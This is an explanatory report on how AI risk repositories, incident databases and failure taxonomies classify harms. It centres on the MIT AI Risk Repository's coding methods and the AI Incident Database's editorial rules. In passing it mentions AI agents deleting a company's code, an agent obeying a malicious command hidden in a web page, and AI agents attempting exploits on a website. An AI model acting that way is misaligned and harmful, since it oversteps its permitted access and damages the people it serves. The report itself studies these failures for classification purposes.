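# AI Risk Repositories and Failure-Mode Taxonomies as Partial Shared Ontologies

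## What a shared classification of AI failures is meant to do

Researchers, companies and public bodies keep catalogues of what can go wrong with AI. A catalogue is any maintained collection of AI risks, incidents, attacks or failures sorted into categories, and each entry is a record. Some catalogues hold warnings from the research literature, some hold press reports of past harm, and others hold logs of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Their maintainers mostly work separately. A shared classification would let them file their findings under the same concepts, so that they could combine their counts and check whether someone else had already found the same failure.

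Groups that classify AI failures often use one word for different things. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reviewed existing classifications of AI risk and found that even familiar terms such as "privacy" and "existential risks" referred to different concepts in different classifications. One group may use "privacy" for a chatbot repeating personal data from its training, and another for a state using AI to watch its citizens. The meaning of "misalignment" also varies. A model that helps its user commit fraud does what the user wants but violates ordinary ethics, so whether it counts as misaligned depends on whose goals or standards a team measures it against.

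The same kind of event can also go by two names. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the handbook for editors of a public collection of reported AI harms, describes a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, and counts this as an AI incident because harm nearly happened. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, classifies near misses as "AI hazards" and keeps "AI incident" for actual harm. Suppose a year brings 60 harmful events and 40 near misses. An editor at the database would report 100 incidents and an analyst at the OECD would report 60. A reader who saw only the totals could not know that the whole difference comes from the definitions.

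The OECD's *Name it to tame it* argues for common terms on practical grounds, because regulators in different countries need the same reference points to work on the same hazards. The OECD also wants each jurisdiction to decide for itself which incidents and hazards fall within its scope. These aims are in tension, because local choices of scope make national counts harder to compare.

### From a list to an ontology

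Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, mention a case of an AI system accidentally deleting all of a company's code. A team recording such cases can organise them in several ways. McGuinness (2001), in *Ontologies Come of Age*, arranged the options along a spectrum from a bare list of terms to a full logical theory. Moving towards the logical theory lets a program work out more without human help.

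A list is a fixed set of terms, such as "code deletion", "data leak" and "false report of success". If everyone picks from the same list, a search for "code deletion" finds every record with that label. A glossary adds a plain-language definition to each term. People can read these definitions but may interpret them differently, and McGuinness does not consider them precise enough for software.

A taxonomy arranges defined categories, usually in a hierarchy. The team might put "code deletion" under "data loss", and "data loss" under "destructive action". If the hierarchy is strict, everything in a narrower category also belongs to the broader one, so a search for destructive actions returns every code deletion even though nobody entered the broader label. This is easy to get wrong. McGuinness gives the example of Yahoo's old web directory, which placed perfume under women's accessories, and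 accessories under apparel. A program that relied on the hierarchy would infer that perfume, like a dress, is made of fabric. The team would make the same mistake if it filed "excessive permissions" under "code deletion" because the two often occur together. A search for deletions would then return systems that had excessive permissions but had lost nothing.

An ontology can represent the link the team wanted because it defines relations between categories as well as the categories themselves. For example, excessive permissions *enable* code deletion, code deletion *is a kind of* data loss, and data loss *causes* financial loss. Once these relations have fixed meanings, a program can answer the question "Which losses of data involved an agent that could delete files without a person's approval?" The taxonomy could not support that query because it had no way to connect a permission to a loss.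 Constraints in an ontology also help catch errors: if its makers declare that no event can be both a near miss and a harmful event, software can flag any record labeled as both.

McGuinness requires only a finite vocabulary, unambiguous meanings and a strict hierarchy for a simple ontology, so a careful taxonomy already qualifies. For AI failures, it is more useful to reserve the word "ontology" for categories plus stated relations that a program can query, because much of what people want to know about a failure is what led to it.

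### Words for what goes wrong

The deletion case also helps distinguish terms that people often confuse. Say a company lets a coding agent delete files on its live servers without approval. That permission is a *vulnerability*, a property of a system that leaves it open to a source of harm. A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. Here, the agent might run destructive commands without checking what they will affect. It could do this repeatedly in a test environment without harming anyone. If it wipes the company's code, that is an *incident*, an event that links an AI system to harm or near-harm. The *harm* is what the company and its customers lose, and the *risk* is the possibility of such a loss, which existed before anyone ran the agent.

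"Hazard" is used less consistently. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) treats hazards and threats as two types of risk source, meaning things with the potential to cause harm. Wei and Heim use "hazard" for a condition of the system that becomes a precondition for incidents once the system interacts with the outside world. They group such conditions under "issues" and reserve "incidents" for events, including near misses. Perset and Aranda's "AI hazard" is broader than either, covering any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

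The table applies three of these sets of definitions to four small cases. The near-harm and shutdown cases come from Atherton and McGregor, and the stop sign case comes from an AI Incident Database page that describes what the database excludes.

| Case | Atherton and McGregor | Perset and Aranda | Wei and Heim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot injures a worker | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| A robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power | Incident | Hazard | Incident |
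| A robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down | Usually not an incident | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Incident, if it could have caused harm |
| Researchers show that altered stop signs fool an image classifier | Issue | Hazard | Issue |

The three definitions agree only when somebody gets hurt. Even the two that count near misses as incidents disagree on the shutdown case, because Atherton and McGregor require that something outside the system prevented the harm. Wei and Heim wrote that no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged as of July 2025, and they did not present their own as settled.

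Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The international standard ISO 31073 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which, as Golpayegani and colleagues point out, includes good effects as well as bad ones. AI risk catalogues usually use the word more loosely, to mean a possible harm from developing or using AI, whether or not it has happened. So the number of entries under a heading doesn't measure danger. If a catalogue had forty entries on biased hiring and two on biological weapons, those counts would reflect what people have written about, not which harm is more likely or more severe.

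### What makes a taxonomy useful

Information-systems researchers have thought about this more formally than most AI risk researchers. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, define a taxonomy *T* as a set of dimensions, each with at least two possible characteristics:

*T* = { *Dᵢ*, *i* = 1, …, *n* | *Dᵢ* = { *Cᵢⱼ*, *j* = 1, …, *kᵢ* ; *kᵢ* ≥ 2 } }

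Every object in a taxonomy must have exactly one characteristic in each dimension. The characteristics must therefore be mutually exclusive, so that no object has two in one dimension, and collectively exhaustive, so that no object has none. Suppose a taxonomy of agent failures has a dimension for what the user lost, with the options "data", "money" and "neither". A failure that loses the user both breaks exclusivity, and the makers must either add "both" or split the dimension into two yes-or-no questions. Adding an option such as "other" is an easy way to make a dimension exhaustive, but it helps very little if half the records fall under it.

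The four categories in Perset and Aranda's own list of harms are not mutually exclusive: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. They note that a copyright violation may fall under both rights and property, and that harm to an election may count as disruption of infrastructure in one country and harm to communities in another. This overlap doesn't matter when deciding only whether an event is an AI incident, but it would distort a comparison of incidents by type.

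Nickerson and colleagues add five qualities that a useful taxonomy needs. It should be concise, with few enough dimensions for a person to keep in mind, and robust, with enough to tell objects apart. They acknowledge that these two qualities can conflict. The taxonomy should also be comprehensive, covering all known objects in its field, and extendible when new ones appear. It should be explanatory, so that someone who knows where an object sits in it learns something about the object's nature without needing every detail.

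That last demand is weaker than it sounds. Other researchers had proposed that a good classification should let people infer unobserved properties of an object. Nickerson and colleagues do not require this, because the Linnaean taxonomy in biology is useful without it. By their standard, a taxonomy of AI failures could be useful even if its users could not infer a failure's cause from its category.

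Nickerson and colleagues do not try to find the best taxonomy, because the right dimensions depend on the purpose. Someone classifying computers by processing power needs different dimensions from someone classifying them by how people use them. Some of the disagreement between AI catalogues is harmless because it reflects different purposes. Some of it probably reflects loose method, which is common elsewhere. Among 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business, Nickerson and colleagues found 30 that did not identify how the categories were chosen.

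### What an ontology has to answer

The usual definition of an ontology in computing is an "explicit specification of a conceptualization", from Gruber's *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications* (1993). Gruber wanted AI systems to be able to share and reuse knowledge. A conceptualization is the set of things, concepts and relations that people presume to exist in some area. An ontology specifies these as classes, attributes and relationships, with constraints on how to use them consistently. One objection is that this definition is too broad, since it covers anything from a glossary to a theory in formal logic. In the encyclopedia entry *Ontology* (2009), Gruber replies that an ontology is an engineering tool defined by its use. Even a glossary would do if people needed only its terms to query a search service.

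Gruber also notes that a system can commit to an ontology without storing its knowledge in the ontology's terms, as long as its inputs and outputs are consistent with the shared definitions. A group with its own catalogue could therefore keep its categories and translate when it exchanges information with other groups, provided that a translation exists.

If a classification is to be judged by its use, someone has to specify that use. Gruninger and Fox's *The Role of Competency Questions in Enterprise Engineering* (1995) does this for models of businesses through competency questions, which an ontology must be able to represent and answer. One example is what will happen if a firm moves one task ahead of schedule and another behind. The ontology must contain the formal rules necessary and sufficient to answer it. The University of Toronto's *Enterprise Modelling Methodology*, which summarises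 this procedure, puts the informal questions before the terminology, so they set the scope before anyone settles on categories.

For AI failures, one reasonable competency question would be "How many separate events did these two databases record last year?" Answering it requires a common definition of an incident and a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same event. "Which of these losses would mandatory human approval have prevented?" is much harder to answer because the ontology must represent how permissions, actions and outcomes are related. Golpayegani and colleagues drew their competency questions from the EU's AI Act, such as how to identify a high-risk system. Answering those questions shows that an ontology can support legal compliance, but not that it can help explain why an agent deleted a company's code.

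### Four kinds of record and three tests

Risk catalogues collect published claims about what might happen. Slattery and colleagues built the MIT AI Risk Repository, which contains 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, according to Golpayegani and colleagues.

Incident databases record events, with news stories or other documents as evidence. The AI Incident Database relies on public submissions and human editors, while the OECD's monitor crawls the web for media reports.

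Attack catalogues list the techniques that attackers use to make an AI system misbehave or to extract something from it. The main example is MITRE ATLAS, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains.

Researchers build failure-mode taxonomies for agents from traces, the step-by-step logs of what one or more agents wrote and did on a task. They read the traces, mark where each run went wrong, and group the errors into recurring types.

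How far such different records can share one set of concepts depends on coverage, agreement between coders, and causal content.

*Coverage* is the share of a stated set of risks, incidents or failures that a catalogue can hold, or does hold. A coverage figure means little unless the set is stated. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Researchers could make that estimate only because they could also estimate how many collisions went unreported.

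*Agreement* is how often independent coders, whether people or models, give the same record the same category under the same written rules. Researchers often report it as kappa, a family of scores on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When agreement is low, a difference between two groups' counts may come from the coders rather than the AI systems.

*Causal content* is whether a category records a mechanism or only a symptom. A symptom is the visible outcome by which people notice a failure, such as data loss. A mechanism is the process that produced that outcome, known well enough to predict what would prevent it. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to check that the harm would probably not have occurred in much the same way without the AI system, but an event can pass that check even if no one knows why the system behaved as it did.

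A catalogue can do well on coverage and agreement without including any information about causes. Two groups might both classify an agent's deletion of code as "data loss", and agree on every similar case, while one blames an instruction that the agent misread and the other blames a malicious command hidden in a web page. Their ontology is only partly shared, because they use the same names for outcomes but explain them differently. They can combine their counts of data losses, but they would still disagree about whether clearer instructions or a filter on web content would have saved the code.

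## How the MIT AI Risk Repository turns published lists into categories

To build the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues looked for documents that already classified AI risks, copied out each risk, and sorted the risks into categories that the team chose. They did not study accidents or test AI systems. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database gives a source, quotation and page number for each risk, so users can check the original wording.

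### Finding and copying the lists

On 4 April 2024 the team searched seven preprint servers and Scopus, a large index of academic papers. They looked for documents that mentioned AI and contained both a word such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review" and a word such as "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They found more through reference lists, later citations and expert suggestions, for a total of 17,288 unique articles.

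Two reviewers then used ASReview, a program that learns from the articles people have marked as relevant or irrelevant and shows them the remaining articles most likely to be relevant first. They planned to stop when four conditions held, including that the last 50 articles were all irrelevant and that four papers the team already knew to be important had appeared. Only three of those papers appeared, and the program had ranked the fourth several thousand places further down. When the reviewers switched to a different model, the fourth paper appeared within the first two results. In all, they screened 7,945 articles and left 9,343 unread.

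The reviewers caught this miss because they already knew the paper, and they would not have noticed the absence of a relevant paper they had never heard of. The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. The database search found 21 of these, fewer than half, while 13 came from following citations and 9 from experts.

To qualify, a document had to be in English, propose its own classification of AI risks, and apply to more than one sector and place. The team excluded taxonomies limited to a single field such as healthcare, a single tool, or a single type of risk such as unfair decisions. It added the last of these exclusions after registering its protocol, to keep only the most relevant documents. As a result, the repository leaves out even very detailed taxonomies of one kind of failure, though it accepts broad lists with little detail.

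Since May 2024 the repository has grown through suggestions from authors, other experts and the public. The team accepted 22 of the 44 documents suggested up to March 2025, and 9 of the 78 suggested between then and December 2025. These additions brought the repository to the 74 frameworks and 1,725 risks reported in the paper's 2026 journal version.

Five authors copied the risks in their original wording because they were following grounded theory, an approach to qualitative research that draws concepts from the material instead of imposing them on it. Each category or subcategory in a source became a separate risk, so a heading such as "privacy risks" can be one record and a narrower entry about leaking sensitive information another. Three of the sources are successive taxonomies by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, and Slattery and colleagues describe some of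 the risks in them as near-identical. The 1,725 records are therefore statements about risk, and the number of different dangers must be much smaller, although nobody has published a count.

### Revising an old taxonomy until it fits

The team used best-fit framework synthesis, a method already used by health researchers that is quicker than building categories from scratch. Researchers start with the existing taxonomy that best suits their purpose and try to assign records to it. They look for common themes among the records that don't fit, add, split or rename categories to accommodate them, and then code the records again. They repeat this until the taxonomy can hold every relevant record.

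Starting with a taxonomy saves time, but it affects what the researchers notice. A team that starts from a list of harms will probably end with a longer list of harms, even if some of its sources are about how organisations make decisions. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tried to limit it by coding the exact words of each source.

The team also needed two starting points, because their sources classified different things. Some grouped risks by how, when or why they arise, and others by the hazard or harm that results. These don't combine well in one list. "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" is a cause that could lead to almost any harm, while "noisy training data" is a specific hazard that could arise by mistake or through sabotage, so neither is a subcategory of the other. The team therefore built a Causal Taxonomy and a Domain Taxonomy, and classified each risk under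 both where the text allowed.

The Causal Taxonomy began with Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The paper classifies dangerous AI systems by when they became dangerous (before or after deployment) and by what made them dangerous (someone's deliberate act, someone's mistake, the environment, or the system itself). Combining the two times with the four causes gives eight paths. Path B, for example, covers systems made dangerous on purpose after deployment, such as a chatbot that someone uses to write fake news for political gain.

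"Cause" combined two questions, who did something and whether they meant to. The team first separated intent from cause, which could be internal or external to the AI system. With options such as "both" and "unclear", that draft allowed 80 combinations. Three authors tried it on a set of risks, found "cause" too broad to apply, and replaced it with "actor". They also separated ambiguous statements from statements about something other than a human or an AI, since one source mentioned aliens. After a second trial, they merged these again into a single "Other" and cut every variable to three values, which left 27 combinations. Four experts and potential users then reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" confused AI agents with AI tools, and compared this to calling a gun an actor when a person shoots someone. The team changed the word to "entity".

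Splitting the cause into entity and intent lets a coder combine AI with Intentional, which fits what many sources describe. When the team translated Yampolskiy's eight paths into its own terms, it always classed danger from within the AI system as unintentional. In the final taxonomy, Slattery and colleagues coded 49% of the risks about AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones as both AI and Intentional.

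| Variable | Value | What the source presents | Share, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A human decision or action causes the risk | 39% |
| | AI | An AI system's decision or action causes the risk | 41% |
| | Other | Another or unclear cause, or humans and AI together | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | The risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 34% |
| | Unintentional | The risk is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% |
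| | Other | The intent is unclear, or could be either | 31% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | The risk occurs before the AI is in use | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | The risk occurs after training and deployment | 62% |
| | Other | The time is unclear, or covers both phases | 25% |

A risk counts as intentional here if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even if no one is malicious. For example, if a company replaces its call-centre staff with AI to save money and expects the layoffs, the layoffs are intentional. Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so the team took it to mean that end users, and not just developers, are using the product.

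The team started the Domain Taxonomy from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022) by Weidinger and colleagues. The paper lists 20 types of risk in six areas: discrimination, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. It was one of the most comprehensive lists in the review, but it covered only language models.

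One author coded 100 risks against the initial six-domain taxonomy. The risks that most often didn't fit involved AI systems failing or being unsafe, attacks on AI systems, and competition or weak governance during development. The team added a seventh domain for safety and failures, and new subdomains for the rest. After the author coded another 100 risks, the team rewrote several labels that made sense only for text. It also added the welfare of AI systems, reasoning that "safety" could cover the safety of AI from humans as well as the safety of humans from AI. The author then coded the remaining 577 risks in the database, and the team separated risks from AI systems that pursue goals that conflict with human ones from risks from AI systems that merely have dangerous capabilities. It later added a subdomain for multi-agent risks, bringing the total to 24.

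| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | 1.1 unfair treatment or portrayal of groups; 1.2 toxic content; 1.3 worse performance for some groups |
| 2. Privacy and security | 2.1 loss of privacy; 2.2 security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems |
| 3. Misinformation | 3.1 false or misleading information; 3.2 pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of a shared reality |
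| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | 4.1 disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; 4.2 cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; 4.3 fraud, scams and manipulation of individuals |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 5.1 relying on AI too much or unsafely; 5.2 people losing control over their own decisions |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6.1 concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits; 6.2 inequality and worse jobs; 6.3 less value placed on human work; 6.4 races between developers or states; 6.5 inadequate governance; 6.6 environmental damage |
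| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | 7.1 AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones; 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 7.3 weak or unreliable performance; 7.4 decisions that people cannot explain; 7.5 the welfare and rights of AI systems; 7.6 multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact |

The numbering here follows the journal version. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website lists fraud as 4.2 and cyberattacks and weapons as 4.3. If two groups used different versions and exchanged only the code numbers, they could misclassify a romance scam under cyberattacks and weapons.

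The Causal and Domain Taxonomies are not fully independent. Subdomain 3.1 covers false information that an AI system spreads inadvertently, and 4.1 covers disinformation that people spread to manipulate others. A fabricated story about an election belongs in 3.1 if a chatbot produced it by mistake and in 4.1 if a propagandist ordered it. The definitions therefore sort these risks by intent before anyone fills in the intent column. In the April 2025 version, 90% of the entries under 4.1 are Intentional, compared with 10% of those under 3.1. That contrast follows largely from how the team drew the boundary, so it should not be read as a finding about how AI risks arise.

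### How a sentence gets its codes

One author codes each risk and discusses difficult cases with the rest of the team. For the first version, one author extracted a risk and another coded it. Since the second version, a single author has done both, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (2024). This makes updates less work, but an author who misreads a risk while extracting it may also code it wrongly, unless they raise the case for discussion.

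The reviewer codes a risk as its source presents it, without guessing what the authors meant. If a source gives several values for one causal variable, such as both before and after deployment, the reviewer enters "Other". If a risk belongs to several domains, the reviewer picks the best fit.

"Other" therefore covers quite different cases. A risk carefully explained as building up during both training and use gets the same timing code as a risk with no stated timing. In the 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues added human-AI interaction to the definition of "Other" under Entity. They recognise that many risks come from such interaction, but users who want to find those risks have to separate them by hand from risks with no clear cause.

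Under the single-best-fit rule, each risk gets only one domain code, although Slattery and colleagues write that the domains are not mutually exclusive. They give AI-generated disinformation as an example of a risk relevant to both Misinformation and Malicious actors. Using one code per risk makes the totals add up, but someone who filters the database for Misinformation will miss the disinformation entries that a reviewer filed under Malicious actors.

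Slattery and colleagues explain the Entity variable using an entry that states that the software toolchain for developing large language models (LLMs) is complex and "could bring threats to the developed LLM". The entry does not specify who would do the damage, and either humans or AI could exploit a toolchain, so they code it as Other.

The other codes also follow from the written definitions, though some are harder to assign. Intent is again Other, because the sentence fits deliberate sabotage and an accidental bug equally well. Timing is harder. Pre-deployment seems natural because a development toolchain is used before deployment, but the authors don't say when the threats would take effect, so a second coder could reasonably choose Other. The domain is easy to code as 2.2, because that definition mentions vulnerabilities in software development toolchains.

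If the sentence had instead been "attackers could slip malicious code into the tools that developers use to build an LLM", the entry would be coded as Human, Intentional and Pre-deployment, still under 2.2. Both sentences could describe the same danger, and the codes differ only because the second wording is more specific. This way of coding is reasonable, because a reviewer who filled in the likely attacker would be adding their own theory to someone else's claim. But it means that the causal codes partly measure writing style.

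Of the 1,612 risks in the April 2025 version, the team coded 1,390, or 86%, against the Causal Taxonomy. Another 135 gave too little information to assess entity, intent or timing. The team discarded the other 87 because they did not fit its definition of a risk, the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence linked to developing or deploying AI. One source, for example, had a heading about governance and regulation but did not explain how regulation was a risk. The team coded slightly more risks, 1,409, against the Domain Taxonomy. For the 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues report 1,480 coded, 136 with too little information and 87 discarded. These total 1,703, leaving 22 of the 1,725 risks unaccounted for.

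The team revised the categories until every relevant risk fitted, so among the statements it had already seen, only those that were vague or weren't risks could fail to fit. The 86% therefore shouldn't be read as a test that the taxonomy passed. New documents are a better test, and they have already led to one change, the addition of multi-agent risks.

### What the causal shares measure

The shares in the table of causes describe risks collected from published lists, though they look like findings about AI. Humans and AI systems cause about equal numbers of the listed risks, intended and unintended risks are equally common, and nearly five times as many risks arise after deployment as before it. The most common combination of entity, intent and timing is a human acting intentionally after deployment (18% of risks), followed by an AI system causing harm unintentionally after deployment (15%).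 The shares are almost the same in the 2026 version, with 42% of risks under AI and 38% under Human.

These are shares of published statements, and they depend heavily on which documents the team has added. When the repository opened in August 2024, 51% of risks were under AI and 34% under Human, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. By April 2025 the AI share had dropped by ten percentage points, most likely because the 22 documents added in between described risks differently.

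Long documents also count for more. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports about 770 risk categories from the first 43 frameworks, or about 18 each. The nine frameworks added in April 2025 contributed about 600, or about 67 each, which was more than a third of the database at that point. An author who divides privacy into ten subcategories affects the shares ten times as much as one who writes a single good paragraph about it. Counting each framework once would remove that effect, but it would give a careless list the same weight as a thorough one.

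The Causal Taxonomy gives different results when applied to incidents rather than published risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses it to classify reports in the AI Incident Database. It classifies 51% of those incidents as intentional, compared with about a third of published risks, and only 2% as pre-deployment, compared with 13%. Neither set of figures shows how harm from AI is distributed, because researchers write about things that have not happened yet, and journalists are more likely to hear about a deepfake scam than about a mistake inside a laboratory. But the gap shows that a user can't apply the shares from one kind of record to the other.

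The rule of coding what the source presents causes the most trouble for the Entity shares. In the April 2025 version, 70% of the entries on unfair discrimination are coded as AI and only 15% as Human. Slattery and colleagues warn that the original authors may have held developers responsible for bias but used phrases such as "the model generates", which lead to the code AI. The 2026 version suggests that regulators could use these shares to choose a response, with training requirements for risks from human decisions and technical standards for risks from AI actions. This could easily lead to the wrong response to discrimination. If a hiring system is biased because an employer chose poor training data, the employer may need training or a legal duty, even if the database codes the risk as AI. The April 2025 version makes much the same point when it advises industry that reducing many of the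 risks attributed to AI requires a human to do something differently.

The database does not record likelihood or severity. In a separate MIT AI Risk Initiative project, 272 experts rank AI risks by severity, among other things.

The 91% agreement that the team reports between two reviewers measures whether they agreed on which articles were relevant, so it is not evidence that risks were coded reliably. In a calibration exercise just before screening the search results, the reviewers independently judged 23 randomly selected articles and agreed on 21. They had not yet assigned any risk to a category. High agreement is also easy to get on such a task. Only 91 documents reached the full reading, out of nearly eight thousand articles screened, so two reviewers could agree on most articles just by rejecting nearly all of them. There is no agreement figure for the coding of risks. Slattery and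 colleagues say they have not tested whether independent users can reliably apply the taxonomies to new risks, and they recommend such a test with coders from outside the team.

### Rival theories in neighbouring rows

The source frameworks use different concepts of risk, a problem that even perfectly reliable coding would not solve. Only eight of the 65 documents in the April 2025 version explicitly defined the term. Some of their definitions closely match those in ISO 31073 and the EU AI Act, and one defines risk as the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The repository stores risks from all 65 documents as the same type of record, whether or not the document defines risk.

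The frameworks also sort risks by different principles. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), one of the newest sources in the repository, describes a taxonomy based on accountability. Its six types include diffusion of responsibility, wilful indifference and weaponisation by states. Yampolskiy's eight paths depend instead on timing and cause. Each scheme implies a view of what matters most for prevention. A focus on accountability would call for making sure someone answers for each system, while a focus on timing would call for asking whether tests before release could have caught the problem.

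Extraction breaks these arguments into separate rows. "Diffusion of responsibility" makes sense in contrast to the other types in its original scheme, which have an identifiable culprit. In the repository it is one of 1,725 entries, and the coder has to code it as Human, AI or Other. None of those values captures a harm that many people produce together and no one is accountable for. The repository cites the original document, so the argument isn't lost, but a user who works only with the codes won't see it.

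Slattery and colleagues hope to reduce illusory disagreements, in which two groups seem to differ only because they use different words, and to make real ones easier to manage, though they don't claim to settle them. In the April 2025 version of the repository, 38% of the entries on concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits are Intentional, 28% are Unintentional and 34% are Other. A researcher can compare what the writers of the Intentional and Unintentional entries thought was happening. Some may disagree about whether powerful companies are seeking control, and others may have different companies or governments in mind. The researcher has to go back to the documents to find out which.

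## How incident databases turn news reports into coded records

Incident databases start from events, usually as journalists described them. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. CNET's *Uber self-driving car kills pedestrian in Arizona* (2018) was one of the first news stories about the crash. The AI Incident Database (AIID) now lists it as Report 639, one of 25 reports under Incident 4.

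AIID records reports and incidents separately. A report is a source document, such as a news story or a court filing. An incident is the editors' short account of an event, with an incident ID number and links to the supporting reports. The current editorial rules describe what must happen to a story like CNET's before anyone can count it or compare it with others.

### From a news story to an incident

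Anyone can submit a news story to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and the Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit that runs it, also searches for new ones, according to Hoffmann and Frase's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023). According to Atherton and McGregor, the submitter enters the story's URL, title, author, dates and full text, and suggests whether it documents an incident or an issue, AIID's term for a hazard that has not yet led to harm or near-harm. If the database already covers the event, the submitter adds its incident ID.

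An editor then checks that there is a specific event and an identifiable AI system, that the system helped cause the event, that harm occurred or a credible chain of events nearly led to it, and that the evidence is adequate.

For the CNET story, only the question about cause is difficult. The car was driving itself, but that doesn't show whether a human driver would have stopped in time. Almost 20 months later, US safety investigators released much better evidence in more than 400 pages of documents. Beene and Levin reported in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (2019) that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers.

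AIID's editors do not have to wait for an investigation like this. They need a source that credibly describes the AI system as an important factor, even if other factors contributed, and they use words such as "reportedly" where the facts are uncertain. They record public allegations of harm without deciding whether each one is true.

Editors normally leave out forecasts, service outages that only inconvenience people, and errors that stay inside testing. They also leave out stories in which AI is only incidental, such as a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme through ordinary access controls. Whether an error counts as an incident can depend on what people do with it. If a lawyer's chatbot invents a court case, that is normally a product error or an issue if the lawyer notices before filing, but it becomes an incident if the lawyer files it with the court.

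Next, the editor checks whether the event is already in the database. If it is, a second article, a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry becomes another report under the existing ID. This grouping is useful because later reports can correct and extend earlier ones, as they do in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 4*, whose reports run from 2018 to 2022. The day after the crash, Quartz reported that Herzberg was at a crosswalk, but a later local report said the car hit her mid-block. Police then released evidence that the safety driver, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over, had been streaming a television show on her phone.

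The editor also writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, whoever was harmed, and the systems involved. Incident 4 lists Uber as both developer and deployer, and "Elaine Herzberg" and "Pedestrians" as the harmed parties. The broader category lets a user find other incidents that harmed pedestrians.

Editors must not guess missing details. If a lawyer used an unnamed chatbot, editors can't list OpenAI as the developer just because ChatGPT is popular. Incident 1828, the newest on the AI Incident Database's front page in mid-November 2026, has such a gap. The research organisation Epoch AI reported that AI agents run by a safety-testing firm had attempted exploits on Epoch's website, but it did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved.

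### The cases that editors find hard

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the cases the editors found hardest among the first 750 or so incidents. One is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care and families fell into severe financial difficulty. AIID records the scandal as one incident, but each family's case could reasonably count as a separate incident.

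The current guide sets an incident's date as that of the earliest documented harm. A long-running scandal can therefore be sorted by year, but a chart of incidents by year will still show it as a single point.

If a popular chatbot makes the same harmful mistake with thousands of people, recording each case separately would overwhelm the database. AIID editors can instead group a separate event under an existing incident as a *variant* if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. But news reports often lack the technical details needed to tell whether two crashes of the same car model had similar causes.

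Incidents vary widely in size. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists a single ID for Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banning more than 8,000 users by mistake. The same list has 15 IDs for AI-generated or manipulated media in Kosovo, several of which cover just one video or image. Atherton found many of the Kosovo incidents by deliberately working back through local news, and warns against treating the cluster as a measure of how often such harm occurs there. Editors may also give one ID to a disinformation campaign and another to a notable episode within it, so adding up IDs may count that episode twice.

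Some harms are spread across so many people that no individual victim can be identified. In Incident 348, YouTube's recommendations allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues say it is unclear whether any single viewer was directly harmed, but they include the incident because they consider political polarisation a harm to society. Someone who disagrees with that view could accept every reported fact and still exclude the incident.

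Finally, editors often lack facts, and sometimes nobody has them. A company may know which version of a model it was running but not publish it, or the relevant logs may never have been kept or may have been destroyed. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even if the law forces companies to report. Better records can give stronger evidence about whether harm would have occurred without the AI system, but they can't always settle the question because it concerns something that did not happen.

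### Why AIID has several taxonomies

An incident ID groups reports of the same incident, but it does not classify the harm or its cause. The AI Incident Database (AIID) lets outside groups add their own taxonomies to classify the shared incidents. Its *List of taxonomies* has three: the CSET AI Harm Taxonomy, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (which covers technical causes), and the taxonomies from the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each contributing group is responsible for its own work. Incident 4 has labels from all three and from an earlier edition of the CSET taxonomy.

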